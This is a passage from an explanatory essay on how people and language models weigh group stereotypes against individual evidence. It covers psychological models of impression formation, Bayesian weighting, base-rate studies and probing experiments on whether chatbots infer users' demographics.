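The calm response conflicts with the stereotype and nearly eliminates the label effect. The push increases the label effect, because under each label it is interpreted as support for that label's stereotype. The accountant even comes out gentler for having pushed someone, an implausible result that a direct link from "pushed someone" to "aggressive" would correct. So a large label effect in the presence of evidence can arise because the perceiver ignored the evidence or because they interpreted it in light of the label. Reducing the label effect therefore requires evidence that is hard to interpret in two ways, since adding ambiguous evidence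 could increase the effect.

Thagard and Kunda report an experiment by Kunda, Sinclair and Griffin that closely resembles the example in the last row. Participants rated a construction worker and an accountant as equally unaggressive after each had failed to react to an insult, but still thought the construction worker more likely to punch someone or curse. Thagard and Kunda attribute this difference to social class. The calm response undermines "aggressive" but not "working class", which has its own links to punching and cursing. They argue that the serial models give no reason to expect different results from different questions. Trait ratings alone can therefore miss a label's effect on predictions about what the person will do.

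The network also doesn't need a separate stage of recategorization. *Coherent and Creative Conceptual Combinations* (Thagard, 1997) gives an example using a racial stereotype that some people hold, in which "Black" suggests a poor neighbourhood, which in turn suggests aggression. If the perceiver also observes that a Black man is well dressed, the network favours "businessman" and rejects "aggressive". If "well dressed" is disconnected from the observed facts, the network accepts "aggressive" again. With "well dressed" included, the network still settles only once, though an onlooker would say that the perceiver had switched to a subtype.

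Thagard and Kunda restrict their theory to fairly automatic impressions, made with little effort or awareness, so it doesn't describe how someone notices a prejudice in her own first reaction and corrects for it. It also covers only the use of concepts the perceiver already has. When those concepts fit together badly, as with a Harvard-educated carpenter, people feel surprised and look for an explanation (perhaps he disliked office life). Looking for one takes another kind of reasoning, which the theory doesn't cover.

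Kunda and Thagard's program, IMP, reproduced the results of many experiments on stereotypes and individuating information, but this is weaker support for their account if the program could have reproduced other results just as easily. Klein and Sherman make this complaint about network models in general. Such models allow the use of two cues to rise together, trade off or be unrelated, so they are hard to refute as general theories, though particular hypotheses drawn from them can fail. But the same flexibility let network models accommodate Klein and Sherman's finding that people who used gender cues more also used facial expressions more, which fit poorly with both Brewer's model and Fiske and Neuberg's.

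### Categories as an outcome

In Kunda and Thagard's example, the perceiver already knows which group the man belongs to. *A Dynamic Interactive Theory of Person Construal*, by Jonathan Freeman and Nalini Ambady (2011), deals with how she identifies his group. Their *dynamic interactive model* is also a network, with nodes for visible and audible cues, categories, stereotypes and the perceiver's goals. Activation can run in both directions. A man's jaw may activate "male" while his long eyelashes partly activate "female", and the two categories compete for a few hundred milliseconds until one dominates. Stereotypes can influence this competition, so they affect categorization as well as result from it.

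Freeman describes an experiment in which participants classified faces that varied gradually from Black to White. Each face appeared with either a business suit or a janitor's uniform, and participants answered by moving a mouse to one of two corners of the screen. The uniform made the answer "Black" more likely and the suit made "White" more likely. When participants classified a face with a janitor's uniform as White, the mouse still tended to drift towards "Black" on the way. Klein and Sherman accept that such a drift shows both answers were active at once, but point out that it can't show how much the clothes and the face each contributed.

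### Where the accounts disagree

The main disagreements are among the continuum model, Brewer's model, and Kunda and Thagard's model. The dynamic interactive model extends the parallel account to the moment of categorization.

| | Continuum model | Brewer | Kunda and Thagard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The category has priority, though the steps may overlap | Each stage waits for the one before | Category and evidence act together |
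| Format | One scale, on which the category can shrink to one attribute among others | Two: the person under the type, or the type under the person | One network of linked concepts, all with the same status |
| Does the category colour the evidence? | Yes while the perceiver is trying to confirm it, less in piecemeal integration | Yes in typing. In personalisation, the person determines what the category means | Yes wherever there are links, and the evidence colours the category too |

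Evidence about the order of processing threatens Brewer's model most, because only her model requires each stage to finish before the next begins. Experiments that find people extracting a category from a face very early are compatible with all three accounts, since a cue that arrives sooner also has more time to influence the result in a network. Evidence that stereotypes affect the categorization itself is harder to reconcile with a strict sequence. Monroe and colleagues, whose results went against the continuum model, conclude that substantial parts of Brewer's model also may not apply to many of the situations it was meant for.

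All the accounts allow a man's occupation to affect how a perceiver interprets an ambiguous push, so that effect alone doesn't decide between them. They differ when the perceiver cares a great deal about him. Brewer's account and Fiske and Neuberg's both predict that she will then interpret the push more by what else she knows about him and less by his occupation. Kunda and Thagard's network has no separate mode for her to switch to, so his occupation keeps its links and loses influence only as other facts outweigh it.

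To settle the question of format, which ratings can't do, researchers need a test like the news about nurses, where they change one general belief and check whether the impression of the individual changes too. In a language model, they can also look for the two formats in the activations.

### Which account suits a transformer?

Current language models are *transformers*. In each layer, *attention* lets every token draw on the activations of the tokens before it. When the model reads a prompt, each layer processes all the tokens at once, but the layers run one after another, and the model generates its reply one token at a time. Conclusions drawn from this design about how models form impressions of users are inferences, not experimental findings.

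Kunda and Thagard's account looks like the best starting point for describing a single pass through the layers. Nothing in the model's design puts group labels first. If a user writes that he is 75 and that he rewrote his website last night, the model can use both facts in the same layer when it processes a later token. How much each fact counts depends on associations the model learned in training. A model may well give labels too much weight, but it would have learned to do so, and a model with different training might not.

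Gemma 2 9B took a clothing designer for a woman even though he had said he was a man, which slightly favours the parallel-process view. On Brewer's account of typing, his hobby should have led the model to a subtype, a man who likes clothes. The model instead chose the opposite category, as one might expect if it simply added up associations and the hobbies outweighed his statement. One example is weak evidence, and a model that processed the cues in some other way could make the same mistake.

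Unlike Kunda and Thagard's network, which keeps updating until it settles, a transformer has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, and a later layer can't send anything back to an earlier one in the same pass. Each layer does add its output to the running activations, somewhat like each cycle adding $\Delta a$. But the activations may not have settled on a coherent impression by the last layer, and the model has to produce a token anyway.

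Order should also matter for a language model in a way it doesn't for the network. In "I'm a construction worker. I pushed someone yesterday", the activations at "pushed" can already reflect the speaker's occupation. If the sentences are reversed, the model can combine the two facts only at later tokens, because a token can't attend to those after it. A label should therefore have a larger effect at the start of a conversation than at the end if labels mainly affect how the model interprets evidence as it reads it. Order should make little difference if later tokens do most of the combining. Anyone with access to a model can test this, preferably with many different labels and acts, because order can also affect replies for reasons unrelated to impressions.

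The serial accounts become relevant again when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, as many now do, because this reasoning can follow stages much like Fiske and Neuberg's. The model might write that the user is probably elderly, consider whether that matters for the question, and then turn to what he has said. Once "the user is probably elderly" is in the context, it can influence every later token, just as Ines's first category limits where she looks next. The model could also write that his age is irrelevant and set the guess aside. Thagard and Kunda likewise leave such deliberate reasoning to a different theory from the one that covers automatic impressions.

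The human motives are harder to match to anything in a language model. Both serial models assume that perceivers stop early to save effort. A standard transformer sends each token through all its layers whatever the user asks, so it can't save effort within a pass by stopping at the category. The length of the written reasoning and the instructions in the prompt can vary, so they seem the most likely places to find a counterpart to the joint mark. A counterpart to personalisation is even more doubtful, since Brewer ties it to emotional investment, and it's unclear what would play that role in a language model.

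Her claim about format doesn't depend on that, however. Although a transformer stores everything as lists of numbers, those lists could organize facts either by category, as an old man who happens to code, or by person, as a Walter who happens to be old. A test adapted from Rothbart's experiment could look for the difference in conversation. Over several messages, a user would describe three retired colleagues, mentioning that one of them missed three meetings and that each of them once lost his keys. The user would later ask the model who is unreliable. A model that has organized the facts by person should name the man who missed the meetings. A model that has organized them under "retired colleagues" should mix up who did what, and should confuse the three men with one another more often than with the user's teenage niece.

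## How much weight group and person should get, and how to measure it

Even if Ines remembers that Walter repaired the page and never confuses him with other old men, she still has to decide how much that one repair should count against what she believes about 75-year-olds. The continuum model, Brewer's model, and Kunda and Thagard's network all describe how people make such decisions, but none specifies how much weight the group should get. Without that standard, nobody can say whether a label effect is too large or too small.

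### The ideal weight

Statisticians have a standard answer for a simple version of her problem. Everyone has a true level of skill with computers, from 0 to 100. In Walter's age group, the levels vary around a mean $\mu$ with a standard deviation of $\tau$ (roughly, the typical distance from the mean). Ines can't observe Walter's level directly. She watches him do $n$ tasks and scores each one. Every score is his true level plus some noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, since tasks differ and people have good and bad days. If the levels and the noise both follow bell curves and the tasks are independent of one another, her best estimate is

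$$\text{estimate} = w\,\bar{x} + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{n\tau^2}{n\tau^2 + \sigma^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of Walter's scores. The weight $w$ comes from comparing the precision of the two sources, and precision is 1 divided by the squared standard deviation. As evidence about Walter, the group mean has a precision of $1/\tau^2$ and the average of his scores has a precision of $n/\sigma^2$. The weight is the second as a share of the total.

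Noisier tasks lower $w$. More tasks raise it, and so does a more varied group, because Ines can then infer less about any one member from the label. Dividing top and bottom by $\tau^2$ gives $w = n/(n + \sigma^2/\tau^2)$, so the group mean gets as much weight as $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ extra tasks. This is Anderson's averaging formula with a weight of 1 for each task and $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ for the category.

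In an invented example, people of Walter's age average 40 and people in their twenties average 60, with $\tau = 15$ and $\sigma = 30$. The group mean then gets as much weight as four task scores. Walter's scores average 70.

| Tasks seen | $w$ | Estimate if he is 75 | Estimate if he is 25 | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 46 | 62 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 55 | 65 | 10 |
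| 16 | 0.8 | 64 | 68 | 4 |

A purely category-based judge would show a label effect of 20 points however many tasks Walter did, and a judge who ignored groups would show none. A label effect of 16 points is the ideal size after one task but four times the ideal size after sixteen.

Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt (2018), in *Unasked Questions About Stereotype Accuracy*, describe the limiting case. Someone who believes that men average six feet, and then learns that a particular man is 5 feet 5, should judge him to be 5 feet 5. The measurement has practically no noise, so $w$ is 1 and the group average gets no weight after a single observation. Few social judgements rest on information this reliable. Jussim and colleagues point out that even well-validated IQ and personality tests predict achievement and behaviour imperfectly.

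In a conversation, $n$ and $\sigma$ are harder to determine. If Walter mentions repairing three pages that all had the same fault, that is closer to one observation than to three. Researchers can estimate the two spreads from people who have answered many related questions, by measuring how much each person's answers vary and how much members of the same group differ from one another.

### From the formula to behaviour

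A label swap is much more informative when the experimenter repeats it with different amounts of evidence. If the label effect starts at 20 points and falls to 10 after four facts about the user, the group has kept half its original weight. The experimenter should also hold the label fixed and change the evidence. If raising all of Walter's scores by 10 points raises the estimate by 5, the evidence has a weight of one half. The two weights add up to 1 for an ideal judge and to much less for a distracted one.

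Language models are convenient subjects for measuring these weights. A person who has judged Walter at 75 can't then judge him at 25 without being influenced by the first judgment, so psychologists usually compare different participants. With a model that has no memory of earlier conversations, researchers can use the same conversation twice and change a single word. The model's replies vary even when the input is the same, so each version needs many runs.

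A label might also change an answer just because it is a different word. To test whether the group causes the change, the experimenter can try several cues to the same group, such as "I'm 75", "I retired ten years ago" or an old-fashioned first name. If the judge infers the group from each cue and the trait from the group, the cues should be interchangeable, except that weaker cues should have proportionally weaker effects. For example, if one name makes the judge 80% sure that the user is old, and another makes it 80% sure that he is young, the estimates with no other evidence should be $0.8 \times 40 + 0.2 \times 60 = 44$ and, similarly, 56. Swapping the names should therefore change the estimate by 12 points, compared with 20 for swapping stated ages. Once the user has given his age, his name should have no further effect. In practice, cues usually convey more than the group. Someone who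 retired ten years ago may also be out of touch with office software, so the experimenter needs several cues with different side meanings.

An experimenter who knows how real users answered can run a stricter test. She subtracts the group mean from each prediction and each real answer, then checks whether the two differences match. This removes the credit a judge gets just for knowing the group. In the worked example, with equal numbers of old and young people, a judge that gives everyone their group's mean achieves a correlation of 0.55 with the true levels, even though it predicts nothing about how people within each group differ.

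The size of the predicted differences also matters. After four tasks, the ideal estimates and the raw averages of people's scores both have a correlation of 0.71 with the true differences within a group. But the raw averages are twice as far from the group mean as they should be. People whose raw average is 20 points above their group's mean have a true level that is, on average, only 10 points above it.

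The formula takes each score as given, but a label can change how the judge scores an act, as in the example of the construction worker's push. To detect this, the experimenter presents the same ambiguous act under both labels and asks about the act itself, for instance whether the push was a joke. The label swap can also provide a hint, because under the formula the label effect only shrinks as evidence comes in. If the effect grows, the label has probably changed how the judge reads the evidence.

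Such a change isn't always a mistake. Solanki (2024), in *Testing Impression Formation From a Bayesian Perspective*, applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, in a form that allows for it:

$$P(\text{trait} \mid \text{behaviour, group}) = P(\text{trait} \mid \text{group}) \times \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{trait, group})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{group})}.$$

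If shoving is ordinary horseplay on building sites but rare among accountants, a shove is weaker evidence of a bad temper in a construction worker than in an accountant. Solanki also notes that the theorem gives the same answer whether the label or the behaviour comes first, so the order wouldn't affect an ideal judge's conclusion.

The predictions in the next table are derived here from the formula and the definitions of the terms, and are not experimental results. The "individuated" judge is the extreme case, who ignores groups and takes the person's average at face value.

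| Test | Category-based | Individuated | Ideal | Surface cues only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label swap after 0, 1, 4 and 16 observations | 20, 20, 20, 20 | No estimate at first, then 0, 0, 0 | 20, 16, 10, 4 | Depends on the wording of the label, with no regular decline |
| Different cues to the same group | Same effect, in proportion to how strongly each points to the group | No effect beyond what the cue reveals about the person | Same effect, shrinking as evidence comes in | A different effect for each wording |
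| Predicted differences from the group mean | None | Right direction, too large | Right direction and, on average, right size | Match the real ones only by accident |
| Ambiguous act under two labels | The reading follows the label | Same reading | Readings differ only if the act means different things in the two groups | The reading follows the wording and doesn't affect other inferences |

A judge that reacts only to surface cues can look like another type on a single test. For example, a chatbot might write simpler replies whenever the word "retired" appears. The label's effect would stay constant as evidence came in, as it would for a category-based judge. But "I'm 75" wouldn't change the chatbot's replies, and it wouldn't make any other assumptions about old people when it saw "retired".

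### Do people give the group too little weight?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). Kahneman and Tversky told 85 participants that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told 86 others that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups then read the same five descriptions and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer or a lawyer. One described Jack, who takes no interest in politics and likes home carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

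Bayes' theorem says how far apart the two groups should have been. The odds that a man is an engineer are the odds before reading the description, multiplied by a factor that measures how much better the description fits engineers than lawyers. That factor is the same for both groups, so their odds should differ by

$$\frac{70/30}{30/70} = 5.44.$$

A description that leads the first group to answer 50% should therefore lead the second to answer 84%. The actual averages were 50% and 55%. Without a description, participants correctly answered 30% and 70%. A deliberately uninformative description of Dick, a married 30-year-old man who was able and well liked, led both groups to answer 50%.

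Kahneman and Tversky also state the principle behind the weighting formula, which is that a prediction should stay closer to prior expectations the less accurate it is likely to be. In another experiment, they told one group of participants that predictions from such descriptions were right about 55% of the time, and told a second group that they were right about 27% of the time. The second group was less confident but relied no more on base rates (how common each outcome is). Experienced officers on an Israeli army selection board made a similar mistake. They knew their assessments predicted results only moderately, with correlations of about 0.2 to 0.4. Yet the final grades they predicted for officer candidates were about as spread out as the real grades, though they predicted too few failures. With a correlation of 0.3, ideal predictions would have been only 30% as spread out as the real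 grades.

All this suggests that people trust thin evidence about an individual too much, but it doesn't show that they set stereotypes aside. Jack seems like an engineer because carpentry and mathematical puzzles fit the stereotype of one, so the participants were stereotyping him even as they neglected how common engineers were. When graduate students ranked the subjects that a tidy, unsociable man named Tom W. might be studying, their rankings correlated at 0.97 with other people's rankings of how similar he was to the typical student of each subject.

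It is also unclear whether people generally neglect base rates. The numbers of engineers and lawyers matter only if the descriptions are a random sample. In *Presentation and Content*, Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) used the same problem to test whether people's use of base rates depends on how they picture the problem.

In 1980, Anne Locksley and colleagues studied the question with social groups, in an experiment that Solanki reviews. Participants judged how assertive a man or a woman was. They rated men higher when they knew only the person's sex, and reading about an irrelevant act didn't change this. The difference disappeared when they read about a relevant act, such as complaining to a store manager. Locksley and colleagues interpreted this as another case of base-rate neglect. By the formula, a single complaint should reduce the effect of the label without removing it. On this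 interpretation, rating men and women the same was a statistical error, even though it looks admirable from the point of view of equality.

Kenneth Rasinski and colleagues objected in 1985 that one can't tell whether people neglect a base rate without knowing what they think it is. They repeated the experiment and asked participants for their own estimates. Participants again rated men and women similarly after a diagnostic act, but they had revised their stereotyped expectations less than their own estimates required. They also treated assertive behaviour as more diagnostic in a woman. That difference can make a label effect disappear even though the perceiver is using the stereotype. Suppose someone believes that 60% of men and 40% of women are assertive (odds of 1.5 and 0.67). If she treats a complaint as 2.25 times as strong evidence of assertiveness when it comes from a woman, she will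 rate the two equally, having used the stereotype both to form her expectations and to interpret the complaint.

*In search of gender bias in evaluations and trait inferences* supports this suspicion. In its two studies, participants used gender stereotypes, although the gender of the person being judged had little overall effect. In the first study, gender did not have more influence when the other information was less diagnostic, which is hard to reconcile with a simple trade-off between gender and that information.

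In 1988, Joachim Krueger and Myron Rothbart varied the strength of the evidence more widely. Their participants judged the aggressiveness of a construction worker or a housewife who had bought a bestseller, complained to a store manager or beaten their child. Solanki counts the work among experiments in which people generally disregarded the category once they had any individuating information, while others cite it as evidence that stereotypes shape inferences. Both readings could be partly right if occupation still mattered after a mild act but not after an extreme one. We would expect this from the formula, because beating a child is far less ambiguous evidence of aggression than complaining in a shop.

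Information about a person can weaken a group label's influence even when it is irrelevant to the judgment. In *Attitudes toward Groups and Behavioral Intentions toward Individual Group Members*, Fein and Hilton (1992) studied how people's attitudes to a political party affect whether they intend to vote for its candidate. Nondiagnostic information about the candidate weakened this link, especially if it was the kind of information that is usually informative. Like the description of Dick, it made people rely less on the group without giving them anything useful to rely on instead. If a chatbot's advice became less stereotyped after some small talk, the cause might be similar, and an experimenter who only swapped labels would mistake it for individuation.

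Solanki compared people's judgements of individuals with Bayes' theorem. In one experiment, 590 students estimated how likely someone was to have a trait, given only the person's group. They also estimated the probabilities needed to calculate the answer with the theorem. Their direct estimates correlated with the calculated answers at only 0.24. In another experiment, 540 students also learned of a behaviour, for instance that a woman often cries, and the correlation was 0.63. But these correlations compare each participant's averages, and most single judgements in both experiments were more than 20 points from the calculated answer. Some calculated probabilities exceeded 100%, so the students' estimates weren't always consistent with each other. People may well adjust their judgements in roughly the direction the theorem implies, but by badly wrong amounts.

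Jussim and colleagues go further in defending human judgement, finding no evidence that people ever systematically ignore individuating information they have. They call reliance on this information one of the largest effects in social psychology. *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, a summary from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, quotes Kunda and Thagard's description of the effects of clear and relevant individuating information as "massive". It adds that stereotypes tend to have little or no effect when people have such information, but often influence judgements when it is missing or ambiguous.

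Comparing effect sizes can't show how well people weigh group and person, however, because experimenters decide how strong to make the evidence. An experiment about child-beating will produce a larger effect of behaviour than one about complaints in a shop. The weight people give each should instead be compared with the ideal weight for the evidence at hand. By that standard, Kahneman and Tversky's results are strong evidence that people overtrust sketchy descriptions, and Rasinski's are a good reason not to take equal ratings as proof that a stereotype has gone.

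### When the group makes a judgement more accurate

Judgments at the individuated end of the scale aren't always the most accurate. The next table shows the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of four judges, using the figures from Walter's example and again assuming equal numbers of old and young people.

| Judge | 0 tasks | 1 task | 4 tasks | 16 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
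| Always gives the group mean | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Always gives the person's average | – | 30.0 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| Ignores groups, but weighs the person's average against everyone's mean | 18.0 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 6.9 |
| Ideal | 15.0 | 13.4 | 10.6 | 6.7 |

After one task, a judge who takes the score at face value makes errors twice as large as a judge who never looks at the person. Their errors are equal after four tasks. The judge in the third row also ignores groups, but pulls each estimate towards 50, the mean of the whole population, and does nearly as well as the ideal judge. So most of the extra error in the second row comes from trusting thin evidence too much, which a judge can avoid without using the group label.

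The ideal judge also knows the true group means, which real perceivers may not. For stereotypes about race, ethnicity and sex in the United States and Canada, Jussim and colleagues report that a sample's average beliefs correlate with the actual group characteristics at about 0.70 or higher, and that one person's beliefs correlate with them at above 0.40 on average. Beliefs about national character, however, are almost completely inaccurate when compared with people's self-reported personalities, though one study that used behaviour as the criterion found high accuracy. Beliefs about the values of Finnish ethnic groups also had little accuracy.

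People can get the size of a difference wrong even when the correlation is high. Political stereotypes in the United States usually have the direction right but often exaggerate the difference by half a standard deviation or more. In Walter's example, exaggerating by half the standard deviation within a group would mean believing that the gap between old and young is 27.5 points when it is really 20. The age label would still help, and the typical error after one task would be 13.7. But a judge who believed in a gap of 40 points would do no better than one who ignored age and pulled every estimate towards 50.

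Few experiments have directly tested whether relying on a stereotype improves judgements of individuals. Jussim and colleagues list a handful, most of which found that it does, but they consider it too early for a firm conclusion. In one of these experiments, participants judged whether men were gay or straight. Conservatives applied their stereotypes more readily than liberals did, and were more accurate than liberals about men who fitted the stereotype but less accurate about men who didn't.

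In the formula, too, using the group reduces the average error but increases it for atypical members. Suppose Walter's true level is 70. After four tasks, the ideal judge will on average put him at 55, 15 points too low. A judge who ignores groups and pulls estimates towards 50 will put him at about 62. For a 75-year-old man with the average level of 40, the ideal judge is right on average, while the other judge is about 4 points too high.

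### The moral case for treating people as individuals

Many people object to judging by group membership even when it is statistically justified. In *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018) asked 199 online participants about a man and a woman who had each performed surgery. About two thirds of American doctors are men, and nurses perform some minor surgery, so the man is somewhat more likely to be a doctor. Yet 93% said the two were equally likely to be doctors. Participants rated someone who disagreed 2.28 out of 7 on average for fairness, justice, accuracy and intelligence. In a later study, participants who could share 30 cents gave such a person 4 cents on average, compared with 10 cents for someone who called the two equally likely.

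But when participants gave their own probabilities after reading about either the man or the woman, their answers depended on the person's sex, much as Bayes' theorem requires. The disapproval also depended on the occupation. For butchers, firefighters and construction workers, at least a third agreed that the man was more likely to be one, and participants did not strongly condemn people who said so. *The base rate principle and the fairness principle* found that before participants learned any individuating facts, their explicit beliefs followed fairness while their implicit beliefs followed base rates. Counterstereotypic facts later changed only the explicit beliefs.

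The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson gives a reason for the objection that holds even when stereotypes are accurate. On his account, treating someone as an individual means respecting them as a person who shapes their own life. This requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of the choices they have made, and not treating their future choices as settled by what other members of their group do. Walter spent a winter teaching himself to code. If Ines discounts this because few men of 75 do that, she fails to give him credit for what he has made of himself, even if her estimates of old men are accurate on average.

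One reply is that evidence about an individual also relies on generalisation. Ines can infer something about Walter's skill from his winter of coding only because people who teach themselves to code tend to get better at it. If every estimate relies on what other people are like, that reliance can't be wrong in itself. Eidelson can accept this, because he asks for reasonable weight on a person's choices and doesn't forbid other evidence. The remaining disagreement is about whether those choices should be weighted only by how reliable they are as evidence.

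Jussim and colleagues defend the accuracy of stereotypes but accept that procedural justice may warrant some loss of accuracy. The loss can be small. After four tasks in Walter's example, ignoring age raises the typical error from 10.6 to 11.5 points but reduces the underestimation of someone like Walter by about 7 points. Accepting the larger error seems fair when the judgement decides a job or a mark, but less so when the person wants his age taken into account.

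## From conversational cues to a social category

A language model can give a user's group too much or too little weight only if it has first placed the user in a group. People categorize others almost instantly when they meet them, which is why Fiske and Neuberg's continuum model starts with categorization. A chatbot that only reads text has to infer from remarks about food or hobbies that a user is probably Asian, and it may never make that inference.

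### Conversations built from stereotypes

The clothing designer whom Gemma 2 9B took for a woman is a simulated user in a set of 14,000 artificial conversations. To build the set, Neplenbroek and colleagues searched 141 social science articles for foods, drinks and hobbies that particular groups like or that people associate with them. They added character traits from an existing bias test, for a total of 404 items, such as miso soup for Asian users, beer for men and going to the mall for teenagers. In each conversation, a simulated user introduces themselves and then makes six requests. For example, a user might say they often eat miso soup and ask what else to try.

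There are four types of conversation:

| Introduction | The six requests | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Names no group | Neutral items, such as bread or watching movies | What the model assumes with nothing to go on |
| Names no group | Items that fit a stereotype of one group | Whether the model infers that group |
| States a group | Neutral items | Whether the model keeps track of the statement |
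| States a group | Items that fit a stereotype of another group | Which cue wins |

The researchers examined Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B in four ways. They trained a linear probe on the introductions alone, with an extra "no information" class for those that named no group. They also measured *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a word, to find which group's name was the least surprising continuation of "I think the race of this user is". The other two measures used the model's answers to direct questions, such as "What is my race?", and to indirect ones, such as requests for books about people from the user's background. An answer counted towards a group only if it named that group and no other.

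When users stated their race and then made neutral requests, the models mostly retained this information. At the end of the conversation, the probe still gave the stated race 99.8% of the time for Gemma, 91.0% for Llama and 74.5% for OLMo.

The next table covers users who don't state their ethnicity. It shows how often each measure pointed to "Asian" after six neutral requests and after six requests about stereotypically Asian things.

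| Measure | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 7.4% → 98.8% | 0% → 24.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Surprisal | 0.8% → 98.4% | 0% → 0.8% | 4.8% → 11.6% |
| Direct question | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Indirect questions | 0% → 0.2% | 2.1% → 25.8% | 2.9% → 4.5% |

The activations suggest that Gemma assigns users to a group far more readily than Llama does, but the answers to indirect questions suggest the opposite. Part of the discrepancy may come from the counting method, which included only answers that named a group. Gemma sometimes wrote about a fitting festival instead, such as Lunar New Year for an Asian user. When asked directly, no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2.4% of its answers for any group.

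The 98.8% figure is weaker evidence of category assignment than it looks. The probe was trained on introductions and may not work well on long conversations. By the end of the neutral conversations, it labelled all of Gemma's users as children, though nobody had mentioned age. Mentioning miso soup could also move the activations towards "Asian" because the text is about Asian food, whoever the user is. Surprisal has the same weakness, since "Asian" becomes a more likely next word in any text about Asian food.

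Llama's answers to indirect questions are better evidence, because there the group affects what the user reads. But a model that has just discussed Korean food might include it in a story about a festival to stay on the subject. An answer about health risks in the user's racial group would be stronger evidence, because those risks have little to do with the earlier topics. One of the five indirect questions about race was about these risks, but the published percentages combine all five.

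### When the user has already said who he is

In more than half of the conversations, the user says they belong to one group and then brings up things that people associate with another. Gender was the easiest attribute to change this way. When men talked to Gemma about stereotypically female interests, the probe read "male" in 55.8% of conversations, down from 99.8%, and "female" in 41.4%, up from 0.2%. The share of indirect answers that mentioned only women rose from 0.6% to 8.6%. The probe misclassified non-binary users more often. When they had stereotypically female interests, it read "female" in 59.8% of conversations and "non-binary" in 37.1%, and 26.3% of the indirect answers mentioned only women.

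The other two models made fewer such mistakes. With Llama, the probe labelled women with stereotypically male interests as men 38.6% of the time. With OLMo, after men who had stated their gender discussed stereotypically female topics, the probe labelled them as men in 42.2% of conversations, down from 81.2%, but never as women.

Race shows a different pattern. When a Black user talked to Gemma about stereotypically Hispanic topics, the probe classified him as Hispanic 74.2% of the time, but only 1.8% of the indirect answers named that group alone. When asked directly for the user's race, Gemma never said "Hispanic", but it gave the right answer in only 18.0% of cases, compared with 71.6% after neutral topics. The conflicting cues seem to have made the model less likely to name any race, even though the user had stated his own.

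A model that ignores a user's statement "I'm a man" and relies on his hobbies instead has put him in the wrong category. It isn't treating him as an individual, because it used the hobbies only to choose another label.

Nor can the model plead that it was weighing the evidence sensibly. Suppose that 999 out of every 1,000 users who say they are men are men, and that each of the six interests is twice as common among women. If the interests were independent of one another, they would together divide the odds by $2^6 = 64$:

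$$\frac{999}{1} \times \frac{1}{64} \approx 15.6.$$

The probability that the user is a man would still be 94%. People who like clothing design are also more likely to have the other interests on the list, so the six together should be weaker evidence than this calculation assumes. An ideal reader would therefore have kept to the stated gender in every conversation.

### Steering towards a group and away from all of them

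Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the models by adding the probe's weights for a chosen class to the activations while the model answered. This worked well when they steered towards the user's stated group. For men with stereotypically female interests, the share of Gemma's indirect answers that mentioned only men rose from 46.4% to 81.4%. For non-binary users with the same interests, the share that mentioned only non-binary people rose from 31.4% to 76.1%. When the steering was much stronger than the level they chose, a story about a man's hobby turned into repetitions of the phrase "tells him he will be a successful son".

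Steering towards "no information" was meant to stop the model from inferring a group when users hadn't stated one, but it worked much less well. Gemma's indirect answers named the stereotyped gender somewhat less often. However, the share of Llama's answers that named "Asian" rose from 25.8% to 32.3% for users with stereotypically Asian interests, and the share that named "Hispanic" rose from 34.3% to 42.0% after stereotypically Hispanic topics.

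A likely reason is that the "no information" class came from bare greetings such as "Hello, how are you?". Pushing the activations towards a greeting doesn't necessarily remove whatever the mention of miso soup added. Even the kind of steering that works only replaces a wrong category with the right one.

### What real conversations reveal

Few people bring up six stereotypical interests in a row, so Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues studied real users in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*. They used 8,011 conversations from PRISM, a dataset from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and another 26,521 from people in India and the United States. The participants had reported their own demographics, so the researchers could check a model's guesses against them.

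Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, read a PRISM conversation and chose one option for each of seven attributes. The table compares the model's score, roughly the percentage of correct guesses, with the score for always choosing the largest group.

| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
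| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Only the first two beat the simple rule. Kimi tended to guess common groups and never guessed that a user was 55 or older. Linear probes on two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, generally did slightly better than guessing in some later layers.

Models may still be able to identify people's groups from what they write. The researchers had switched off Kimi's written reasoning, and each guess relied on a single conversation. As described earlier, Claude Fable 5 did very well at matching answers to authors of different ages, though it had only three authors to choose from. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) argues that phrasing, syntax and combinations of topics contain clues to identity, which a model can piece together even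 after someone has removed all explicit statements. But that work is about a model whose task is to identify the user, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot helping with a cover letter makes the same inferences unprompted.

If models made such inferences unprompted and acted on them, members of different groups should get clearly different advice. The researchers asked Llama, Gemma and the newer Qwen 3.6 27B the advice questions mentioned at the outset. Some differences between groups were statistically significant, but the largest significant salary gap was only $571, compared with up to $20,000 between individual conversations. On the yes/no questions, the largest gap between groups was just under 5 percentage points, compared with up to 50 between individual conversations.

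### How a topic can stand in for a group

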